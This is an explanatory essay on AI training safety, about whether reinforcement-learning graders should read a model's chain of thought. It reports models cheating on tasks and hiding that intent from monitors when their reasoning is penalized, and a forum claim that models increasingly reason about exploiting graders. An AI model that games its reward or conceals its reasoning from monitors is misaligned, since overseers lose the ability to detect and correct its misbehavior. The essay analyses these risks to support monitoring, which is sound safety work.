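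Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A training grader that reads this chain of thought could catch cheating that the result doesn't show and penalize bad intentions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, sets out OpenAI's initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not see this reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

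A model that cheats and is penalized for planning the cheat in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and made models hide their intent. OpenAI acknowledged that optimizing the reasoning may improve performance in the short run, but recommended against optimizing it strongly so that monitors could keep using it.

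According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model whose reasoning states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one whose reasoning omits it. A developer may therefore prefer a model whose reasoning looks worse. OpenAI now tests during training how well monitors can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

The practice gives the grader less information. Two runs can reach the same correct answer, one through sound work and the other through a shortcut that only the reasoning reveals. A grader that can't see the reasoning gives both the same reward, so training reinforces the shortcut. The loss in ordinary accuracy may be small, as it was on the phone tasks described earlier. It is probably larger for deliberate cheating, where the reasoning may be the only evidence.

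A developer can recover part of this information by having a separate monitor read the reasoning and alert people, who then repair the task or the grader. The repaired grader can penalize the cheating itself, based on the model's actions and their results. But if the developer automatically discarded every run with suspicious reasoning, the model would learn only from runs with clean reasoning, which could reward concealment almost as much as penalizing suspicious reasoning directly.

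Even a developer with a policy against grading a model's reasoning can do so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence about whether the models had become harder to monitor. That is reassuring about this accident, but it doesn't show that stronger or longer training pressure on the reasoning would be harmless.

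Other kinds of training can also affect a model's reasoning, even when graders can't see it. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* objects that AI companies still fine-tune models on selected examples of reasoning without showing that this leaves harder forms of misbehavior detectable. The commenter reports that recent Anthropic models, too, increasingly reason about how to exploit their graders as training proceeds. If so, the reasoning becomes more valuable as evidence during the same training that could teach a model to hide it.
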